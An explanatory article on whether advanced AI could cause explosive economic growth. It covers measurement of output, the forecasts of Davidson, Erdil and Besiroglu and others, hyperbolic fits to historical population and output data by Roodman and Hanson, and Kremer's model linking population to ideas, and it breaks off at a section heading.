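# Explosive economic growth from advanced AI and the bottleneck objections

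## What explosive growth means and how it would be measured

Explosive economic growth means growth in world output of 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the rate of recent decades. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast. Some economists and AI researchers think that AI able to do most of the work people now do could cause such growth, possibly within this century. They base their arguments on growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over the long run. Their critics use much of the same theory to argue that some tasks, materials or institutions would change too slowly and hold back the rest of the economy.

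Two long reviews set out the case for explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed how likely it is, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined three arguments for it and nine against it at the research institute Epoch AI. They cite an earlier model, published by the economist Robin Hanson in 2001, in which machine intelligence raises annual growth from 4.3 percent to about 40 percent.

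### Output, growth rates and doubling times

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services it produces in a year. It excludes the flour a baker buys, for example, because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour. Statistical agencies then adjust for inflation, so that GDP rises when people produce more or better things but not when only prices rise. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of GDP over all countries.

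Growth compounds, so a modest difference in the yearly rate becomes a very large difference in the level. An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which for low rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think most people misjudge growth rates for this reason. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they advise first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which already sounds like a lot, takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent.

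| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times the start | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9.5% | 7.6 years | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times | over a billion times |

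These figures hold only if growth jumps to its new rate on the first day. If growth rises gradually, as Moll and Imas point out, it has to be even faster in later years to reach the same level in the same time.

### Where the threshold sits

Davidson calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30 percent in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu require GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any previous year. The two tests differ only after GWP has fallen. If a catastrophe cut GWP by 30 percent and the world regained its old output within a year, growth in the recovery year would be 43 percent. That would pass Davidson's test as he words it but fail Erdil and Besiroglu's. Such rebounds occur in single countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects Kuwait's economy to shrink by 16.7 percent in 2026 because of the war in the Gulf, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment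 props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). A full recovery the next year would be 20 percent growth, but Kuwait would be no richer than it was in 2025.

World growth is far below the threshold. The same IMF outlook puts it at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. Davidson reports that in the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes (the economic frontier), output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900.

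The fastest sustained growth on record in a large economy comes from countries catching up with the technological frontier. China averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018 on Davidson's figures, and Erdil and Besiroglu put its best single years at around 15 percent. They find this reassuring because 30 percent is only double what China has already achieved. The comparison helps show how quickly a society can build factories, roads and power stations. It is much less informative about technological progress, because China could import machines and methods that other countries had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

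Davidson gives a different answer to the objection that 30 percent growth is far outside experience. He notes that growth of 0.3 percent, which the world reached around 1400, was also unprecedented, and so was 3 percent in the early twentieth century. How strongly this record supports his argument depends on the historical data and the curves people fit to them.

### Labor, capital and technology

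Growth economists usually write output as the joint product of workers, equipment and know-how. In the simplest version, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use for part of their argument,

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. Better technology and better organization both raise it. If labor and capital both grow by 10 percent, output grows by 10 percent. If capital alone grows by 10 percent, output grows by only about 3 percent, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. In the extreme case Davidson describes, all the workers are already busy running the machines they have, so more machines add very little.

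Ordinary investment alone is very unlikely to raise output by 30 percent in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put US output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion. For output to grow by 30 percent, the capital stock would have to grow by about 127 percent within the year, even if the workforce and TFP each grew by a generous 1 percent. Investing the entire $20 trillion, with nothing left for consumption, would have added only 29 percent to the stock, before depreciation.

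Growth could still become explosive if TFP rose far faster than it ever has, or if an accumulable input took over the work that people do. An input is accumulable if a society can get more of it by investing part of its output. Machines are accumulable, but human labor in modern economies is not. Most of the argument about AI and growth concerns what would happen if AI made labor accumulable.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and one-off growth

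Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate forever, and hence the same doubling time. Hyperbolic growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Both fit one equation,

dY/dt = k × Y^c

with c equal to 1 for exponential growth and greater than 1 for hyperbolic. Take c = 2, so that the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, and start at 3 percent. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next takes 8, the one after that 4. Growth passes 30 percent after 30 years, and a little over three years later the equation gives infinite output. Nobody believes that part. Davidson's reply to people who reject such models because of it is that every model holds only within some range, and that this one would stop applying well before infinity, for instance when the economy ran into physical limits. He adds that some models have growth rising without limit and never reach infinity at all.

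Explosive growth need not be hyperbolic. An economy growing at a steady 30 percent a year would qualify, and so would one that made a single very large jump. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, while a level effect is a one-off rise in output, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Output still grows fast while a level effect is under way, and how fast depends on how long the rise takes. Erdil and Besiroglu consider cases in which automation eventually multiplies output a hundredfold and then stops. That works out to growth of 58 percent a year if it takes 10 years, just under 30 percent if it takes 18, and about 12 percent if it takes 40. They concede that this argument doesn't rule out a long transition.

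A set of scenarios from the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell the two effects apart. The company's economists modeled US GDP in 2030 under "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" assumptions about AI, and stressed that these were not predictions. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives the results as levels, with GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, gives them as growth rates of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year.

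*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) models US output growing from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $34.1, $36.3 or $44.4 trillion four years later, depending on the scenario. Growth averages 2.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent a year in the three scenarios, so the 5.4 and 15.4 percent rates presumably describe the end of the period, when growth has picked up. Whether the extreme scenario contains a growth effect depends on what happens after 2030. If growth fell back to 2 percent, Americans would stay about a third richer than they would otherwise have been, but there would be no lasting increase in the growth rate. Even at its peak, growth in this scenario is only about half the explosive rate, and in only one country.

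### Substitution

The most important term in the arguments about bottlenecks is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily buyers or producers swap one thing for another. More exactly, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

If eggs become 10 percent more expensive relative to flour and a baker responds by using 3 percent fewer eggs per bag of flour, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.3. Because σ is below 1, eggs and flour are complements, and no amount of flour makes up for a shortage of eggs. Goods with σ above 1 are substitutes, as butter and margarine are for many cooks, and a baker can do without either one.

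The value of σ also determines how spending is divided between goods. Suppose that flour becomes ten times cheaper relative to eggs and σ is 0.5. Bakers then use about three times as much flour per egg, but their spending on flour relative to eggs falls to less than a third of what it was. The abundant good's share of the budget therefore shrinks, whereas it would grow if σ were above 1.

### What GDP could miss

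GDP growth is an average of the growth in quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. Statistical agencies update the shares as prices change and chain the yearly growth rates together. Suppose the quantity of AI services doubles every year while everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by 51 percent if AI services make up half of spending, but by only about 4 percent if they make up 2 percent.

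Past revolutions ended with small shares like that. In her Bennett School of Public Policy essay, Coyle cites William Nordhaus's work on the price of light. In the mid-nineteenth century, a person had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century, under half a second. Electricity generation now makes up about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent.

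This is mostly not a flaw in GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu find that when consumers have a constant elasticity of substitution between goods, GDP with these shifting weights grows exactly as fast as an index of consumers' well-being. Light has a small weight because people who have plenty of it gain little from more. So if AI made some things nearly free and GDP hardly moved, the statistics could be accurate. The result assumes a fixed list of goods, each with a price and a stable quality, and GDP is a less reliable measure of well-being where those assumptions fail.

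Output statistics tend to leave out the gain to people who get a new product for the first time, because an agency can track a product only once it is on sale and in the survey. Erdil and Besiroglu mention electric vehicles, which took years to enter the figures properly. Quality improvements are even harder to capture. If a tutoring program costs the same as last year but teaches twice as well, measured real output stays flat unless the agency notices the improvement and puts a number on it. Free goods such as Wikipedia and web search have no price, so they get no weight in the figures. A short burst of growth could also fall between two surveys.

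Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an estimate by Leonard Nakamura and two co-authors, who found that counting free content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent. Other estimates are higher, at some tenths of a point. To make true growth of 30 percent look like 3, the statistics would have to miss 27 points a year, dozens of times more than even the higher estimates. These figures come from a period before capable AI, when free content was a small part of what people consumed, so the omission could be larger in future.

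Erdil and Besiroglu also cite studies which found that early GDP estimates in the US and other rich countries do not differ systematically from later, fuller estimates. These studies give only limited support, because the later estimates treat free goods and quality in much the same way as the early ones, so both can miss the same output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the statistics undercounted the contribution of information technology, and they put the chance that mismeasurement would hide explosive growth at between 10 and 33 percent. They also define output as what agencies would record under conditions at least as good as today's, which assumes away some of the problem.

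They also reply that GDP was only ever a proxy for what they care about, the ability to change the physical world. They say energy use, military strength and computer chip production could grow explosively even if GWP did not. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, also accept that GDP may not fully capture AI's effect on people's welfare. A cheap pill that cured a common cancer would be enormously valuable but might add very little to GDP.

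Both points are fair, but the forecasts are about GWP, so someone who falls back on chips or energy when GWP disappoints is defending a different claim. Chip output can also soar while most of the economy changes little, as happened with the supply of light. Physical measures are useful mainly as a cross-check. If energy use, construction and chip production were all growing 30 percent a year while GDP grew 4 percent, it would be reasonable to suspect the GDP figures.

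### The rates and odds on offer

Estimates of future growth range from about 2 percent a year to 100 percent. In a 2018 expert survey described by Davidson, economists expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and none saw as much as a one-in-ten chance of an average above 6 percent. Davidson considers this the best evidence against explosive growth from conventional forecasting, but notes that the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 and that the survey did not mention the possibility of advanced AI. Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, but they say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in the *New York Times* that AI could push growth to something like 10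 to 15 percent. They also quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the coming decade could see growth of 30 percent a year and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

These claims conflict less than their spread suggests because they cover different periods. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, while the two big reviews cover the whole century.

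Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. Both figures are lower bounds, so the product is too, and elsewhere in the same work he puts his overall probability at about 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu report this overall figure as conditional on advanced AI, but in Davidson's text it is unconditional, and the conditional figure is more than one in three.

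Their estimate is higher. If AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy arrives this century, they think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent, and they call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. In the introduction they make a stronger claim, giving about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen by 2100, but in the body of the paper they argue only for the conditional claim. The overall probability depends heavily on how likely such AI is to arrive. Someone who accepted Davidson's minimum of 30 percent for its arrival, and even odds of explosive growth if it does arrive, would put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 15 percent.

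## Fitting curves to long-run population and output

Davidson's reply that 3 percent growth was itself once unprecedented rests on estimates of world output over thousands of years. Most researchers who fit curves to these estimates have found that the world economy grew faster as it got larger, and some of their curves reach infinity this century. The most thorough attempt is by David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, who explained it for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and set out the statistics in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

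Roodman accepts that the ordinary forecast is reasonable. Population growth is slowing, poor countries will eventually finish catching up, and world growth should then settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. He wanted a second forecast based only on how growth has changed in the past.

### Twelve thousand years of estimates

The table gives Roodman's figures for selected years, in 1990 dollars. The last column shows average yearly output growth since the previous row.

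| Year | Population (millions) | GWP (billions of dollars) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1.6 | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 22 | 0.06% |
| 1 CE | 168 | 78 | 0.13% |
| 1000 | 265 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1700 | 603 | 397 | 0.19% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 741 | 0.5% |
| 1870 | 1,276 | 1,128 | 0.8% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 2,767 | 2.1% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
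| 1973 | 3,923 | 16,009 | 4.9% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 36,806 | 3.1% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 73,640 | 3.7% |

The first doubling of output took about six thousand years, and the latest took 19 years. Davidson makes the same point with growth rates. Annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE and reached 0.3 percent around 1400, more than six thousand years later. The next tenfold rise took about five hundred years, so another might take only decades.

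But the acceleration was far from steady. Growth fell by about two-thirds in the first millennium CE. Davidson's date of 1400 comes from a single century of faster growth during the recovery from the Black Death, after which growth dropped back. In the seventeenth century it was 0.13 percent a year, no higher than in the last thousand years BCE. Growth rose well above all earlier rates only after 1700.

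### The hyperbolic curve

The equation for hyperbolic growth from the previous section, with c written as 1 + b, is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate,

g = a × Y^b

Every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b. With b = 1, as in the earlier example, the growth rate doubles too, and with b = 0.55 it rises by 46 percent.

To solve the equation, it helps to follow the quantity Y^(−b), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −b × Y^(−b−1) × dY/dt, and substituting the first equation leaves just −a × b. That is a constant, so Y^(−b) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

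Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − a × b × t

When the right-hand side reaches zero, output is infinite. This happens after Y₀^(−b) / (a × b) years, and because the starting growth rate g₀ equals a × Y₀^b, the waiting time is simply

1 / (b × g₀)

If growth starts at 3.5 percent a year, roughly the pace of the 2010s, and b is 0.55, output reaches infinity after 1 / (0.55 × 0.035) = 52 years. The first doubling of output takes between 16 and 17 years, the second 11 and the third less than 8. Growth passes 30 percent about six years before output reaches infinity, when output is 50 times its starting level. With b = 1, output would reach infinity after 29 years.

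So the date depends only on today's growth rate and b, and ancient history affects the forecast only by helping to estimate b.

### Fits to population and output

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this curve to two thousand years of world population data. They argued that exponential growth suits a population whose members don't affect one another. But people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, so their growth rate should depend on how many of them there are. Their estimate of b was close to 1, and they predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman suspects that they chose the date first, somewhat informally, and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

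As of October 2026, that date is about five weeks away. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the paper appeared, and had halved by 2020. When Roodman applied his method to population alone, with data up to 2019, the median date at which projected population becomes infinite moved to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

Roodman concentrated on output because he considers it a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate. Output growth has also slowed much less than population growth. His main innovation was to include random shocks that hit the economy at every moment. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors, so in their models a plague in one century had no consequences for the next. In Roodman's model, a shock that lowers output also lowers later growth, because growth depends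 on output. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to price stock options.

Roodman then looked for the parameter values that made each observation most probable given the one before it. From 35 observations between 10,000 BCE and 2019, he estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then ran the fitted model forward thousands of times from 10,000 BCE. In one simulated history the economy took off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

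When the projection starts from 2019 instead, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the fitted model it is practically certain. The projections become hard to believe well before then. The simple curve without shocks has world output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times its 2019 level.

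He also checked how well the model describes the past. For each date, he refitted it to earlier data only, simulated forward, and noted the percentile of actual output among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above 90, and all four since 1990 were low. Output therefore grew much faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history would suggest, and more slowly in recent decades. A good overall fit to data spanning four orders of magnitude can hide such errors, and these two periods matter most for a forecast.

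### A few separate eras

The industrial revolution is easier to fit if growth comes in steps. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted a series of exponential eras to 54 estimates of world output, most of them by the economist Brad De Long.

Hanson's preferred version has three eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which took over around 4900 BCE. Under industry it doubles every 6.3 years once the transition is complete. A separate parameter sets how abrupt each transition is. The switch to farming was sharp, which he attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labor. The switch to industry has been gradual, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

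Hanson forecast the next era by assuming that growth would speed up about as much as it had in earlier transitions. Industry doubles output about 140 times faster than farming, and farming did so about 250 times faster than hunting. A similar jump would cut the doubling time to between one and two and a half weeks. To estimate the timing, he assumed that an era ends after output has doubled about as many times as in previous eras. By that rule, the industrial era should have ended in 1976 or 1996. A simpler version with four eras gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. Hanson concluded that a jump could come within a century.

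Hanson's model of separate growth eras fits much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three, so it would fit better even if history had no real eras. His forecast of the next jump has even weaker support, because it extrapolates from two transitions, or three if the evolution of animal brains is included, as Hanson sometimes does.

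His preferred fit also matches later growth poorly. In it, industry's contribution overtakes that of the older economy in 2020, when growth should be the average of the old rate, under 0.1 percent, and the new one, about 11 percent, or 5.5 percent a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was about 3.6 percent.

### How much of the early record is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel criticized the hyperbolic curve in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020). He tested and rejected the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output (b = 1) until the twentieth century. He also argued that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up at all in the centuries before the industrial revolution.

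The way researchers built the early figures supports him. For population before 1500, Roodman relied mainly on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who drew on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses and defended their method by saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later authors have mostly copied or adjusted earlier estimates.

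Income per person is harder to estimate. Roodman set it at $400 a year, a subsistence income, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He then used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and filled the gaps by assuming that income moved in step with population. His output series before 1500 is therefore based mostly on population estimates. The assumption also makes income per person fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

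De Long instead estimated incomes back to 1 million BCE from population growth. He assumed that income per person was higher when population was growing faster, as it was between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. His estimates rise substantially over the first millennium CE, whereas Maddison's fall slightly. Using De Long's figures to test for acceleration is partly circular, because he calculated output from population growth rates, and curve fitters then use that output to estimate how growth depends on output.

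The figures for the Stone Age are less reliable. Hanson took the population between 1 million and 500,000 BCE to be half a million, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the population density and land area given in that paper and got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily accepted that there was probably a mistake. The corrected figure would be more than double the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, which would contradict Hanson's account of slow, steady growth in the hunting era. Roodman's own figures for the period come from a 1960 article and are also largely speculation.

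In a database that climate modelers use, population estimates have an uncertainty of 75 percent either way in 1 CE and 25 percent in 1700. If output estimates are equally uncertain, average growth between those dates could have been anywhere from 0.05 to 0.19 percent a year. Growth averaged 0.13 percent over the previous thousand years, so it is impossible to tell whether it then sped up or slowed down. But even the top of the range is far below the 0.5 percent of 1700 to 1820, so there is little doubt that growth accelerated with industrialization.

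Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming accelerated growth in different regions at different times. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but thought it more likely that growth within each era followed no simple pattern and stayed below a rough ceiling. Another participant explained how smooth change could produce a sudden rise in growth. If people get food from both gathering and farming, and only farming improves, total growth barely changes until farming provides a large share of the food, and then it rises quickly.

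Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong number. Growth speeds up and the curve reaches infinity for any b above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He added, fairly, that Garfinkel had not specified how actual output should scatter around each curve, so there was no rigorous way to say which fitted better. But he agreed that growth may have come in episodes, as his own tests had suggested, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. He also admitted that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument.

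Explosive growth is compatible with an episodic history, and Hanson's forecast, which assumes one, is more extreme than Roodman's. But in an episodic history a larger economy doesn't automatically grow faster, the way it does on a hyperbola, so forecasters have to identify what would cause the next acceleration.

### The earliest data and the years since 1960

Because the early figures are so doubtful, Roodman re-estimated his model on several versions of the data.

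| Data used | Estimate of b | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019, one point per decade after 1950 (his preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, early output cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
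| Preferred version, early output raised by up to 170% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred version, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Changing the ancient figures moves the projected date by only a few years. Adding Stone Age data also has little effect on the date, but it makes the model a much less plausible account of history. When Roodman fitted the model to every observation since 1 million BCE and simulated forward from then, the human economy took off in only about 2 percent of the simulations. He thinks one reason may be that language, which appeared some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how growth works.

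The modern data matter much more. Using every year after 1950 instead of one point per decade delays the predicted infinity by about two decades or more, because the model gives recent steady growth more weight. Roodman prefers the decade version because yearly figures include booms and recessions unrelated to the long-run trend. That is reasonable, but it favors the earlier date.

Another problem is that adding 19 years of data moves the predicted date of infinity 16 years later. With the preferred series ending in 2000, the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2031, 31 years after the data end. With data to 2019, it reaches infinity in 2047, 28 years after the data end.

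By the formula for the waiting time, with infinity 28 years off and b at 0.55, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5 percent a year, nearly twice the actual rate. Roodman rereleased the technical paper in May 2026 with the data still ending in 2019. If the 2047 date were right, growth in 2026 would be nearly 9 percent, almost three times the IMF's forecast. The example earlier in this section, which starts from the actual growth rate, reaches infinity around 2071.

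World output began to depart from the curve around 1960. Scott Alexander's *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) plots how long world output took to double at each point in history. For most of the record, the doubling time fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. The essay's subtitle calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, where the singularity is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Roodman's results agree on the timing, since each observation from 1960 onward ranks lower in his model's predicted range than the one before it. He does not think this settles the matter, because growth has slowed and recovered before, and sixty years is short compared with the whole record.

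Like Davidson, Roodman does not take the projection of infinite output literally. His model leaves out the time new ideas need to spread, the limited flow of energy that reaches the Earth, and the way people adapt to changing circumstances. When he let economic activity deplete natural resources in a more detailed simulation, output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the projections as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and that growth could rise or fall sharply.

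Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's review, judged in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the historical record, and said he was far from confident. That seems about right for the whole record, though the years since 1960 fit badly. Davidson would rely mostly on the recent steady growth to forecast the near future and give the long series more weight for later in the century. The case for giving it more weight gets weaker with each decade that growth stays near 3 percent, unless there is a specific reason to expect acceleration to return.

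## Why more people meant faster growth, and why that stopped

Economists who think acceleration could return usually start from a theory of why growth sped up in the past. In this theory, larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. If machines could do research, they might supply the ideas that a larger population would have produced.

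### Ideas and people

Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plow or a loaf of bread. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Inventing the wheel takes as much effort in a village of a hundred people as in an empire of a hundred million, but the empire has a million times as many people who might invent it and who can use it.

The other half of the theory comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus. He argued that population grows until income falls back to the level at which births match deaths, so better farming produces more people but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries and found that before 1500, those with better technology or more productive land had denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

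Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the two halves together. In the simplest version of his model, people work a fixed amount of land, and output is

Y = A × P^α

where P is population and 1 − α is land's share of output. Income per person is then A × P^(α−1). If income always returns to the same level, A has to rise in proportion to P^(1−α), so

growth rate of P = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

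Kremer considers one-third a generous figure for land's share. At that value, technology that is 1 percent better feeds 3 percent more people.

The model also needs a rule for how fast technology improves. Economists call it the idea production function, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to estimate it, uses the common form

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Here R is research effort and c sets how productive it is. The exponent λ measures how much more progress a larger research effort brings at a given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder further progress gets as technology advances.

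Kremer first assumed that everyone is equally likely to invent something and that progress never gets harder. Then R = P, λ = 1 and φ = 0, and the growth rate of A is c × P. Substituting this into the population equation gives

growth rate of P = (c / (1 − α)) × P

This is the hyperbolic equation of the previous section with b = 1. With other exponents, the growth rate is proportional to P^(λ − φ(1−α)), so growth still accelerates as long as λ/φ is greater than land's share of output, 1−α. The ratio λ/φ is the returns to research, r, the percentage by which A eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.

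### Kremer's test on world population

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990, using mostly the same population estimates that Roodman later used. When he regressed population growth on population size, he found that each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points higher per year. The intercept was practically zero, as the model predicts, and the regression explained 92 percent of the variation in population growth. Starting the data in 200 BCE instead barely changed the slope, and three other published population series gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82.

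Random errors in the ancient figures would tend to hide this pattern. An undercount in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly.

Much of that 92 percent, however, comes from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose sharply. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the line explained only 62 percent. He points out that growth averaged 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073 percent from then until 1600, so it was already speeding up before industrialization. But in his table, growth in the last thousand years BCE was 0.12 percent a year, faster than in the next 1,600 years, even though the population was smaller. Kremer attributes the periods of slow growth to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

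Kremer rejects another explanation, that technology sped up by itself because each invention made the next one easier, regardless of how many people there were. To match the population record without any effect of population, φ would have to be about −3, so that doubling A made technology grow eight times as fast. A roughly doubled after the Second World War, and growth did not rise anything like eightfold.

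### Regions cut off by the sea

His other test compares places instead of dates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded land bridges and separated several human populations. Regions with more land presumably started with more people, so they should have made faster progress. The table shows Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. The last column gives the densities his equation produces if he sets research productivity to match the Old World.

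| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On the small Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If land area had nothing to do with technology, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

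The model predicts the ranking of the regions better than their actual population densities. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density, and it matches the Old World only if research productivity is about six times as high as in Kremer's regression. Kremer suggests that there may have been more people in 10,000 BCE than he assumed, and that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact with Eurasia to count as part of the same region. Adjusting for both raises the model's figure for the Americas to about 0.2.

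Five regions are also a small sample, and they differed in more than the number of potential inventors. A larger landmass, for example, has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. Tasmania is harder to explain that way because its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill. This suggests a small, isolated population can struggle even to keep the technology it has.

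In Kremer's model, the population that matters is everyone who shares ideas, so more populous countries need not grow faster today. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer, because it was better able to use technology invented elsewhere.

### The demographic transition

In the simple model, population rises immediately to whatever level technology can support. In reality, population takes time to grow. Kremer's fuller version includes this delay, and technology eventually improves too quickly for population to keep up, so income per person starts to rise.

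As incomes rise, people at first have more surviving children, but past a certain income they have fewer. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that higher wages mean parents, especially mothers, give up more income when they spend time on children, and that parents spend more on educating each child. Davidson dates this move to small families, called the demographic transition, to about 1880 in the countries with the most advanced technology.

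After the demographic transition, extra output no longer increased the population, and so the labor supply. Societies could still invest in machines and research, but Davidson argues that capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. The break was large. At 2019's population of 7.6 billion, Kremer's regression line would put population growth at 4 percent a year, about four times the actual rate.

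### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

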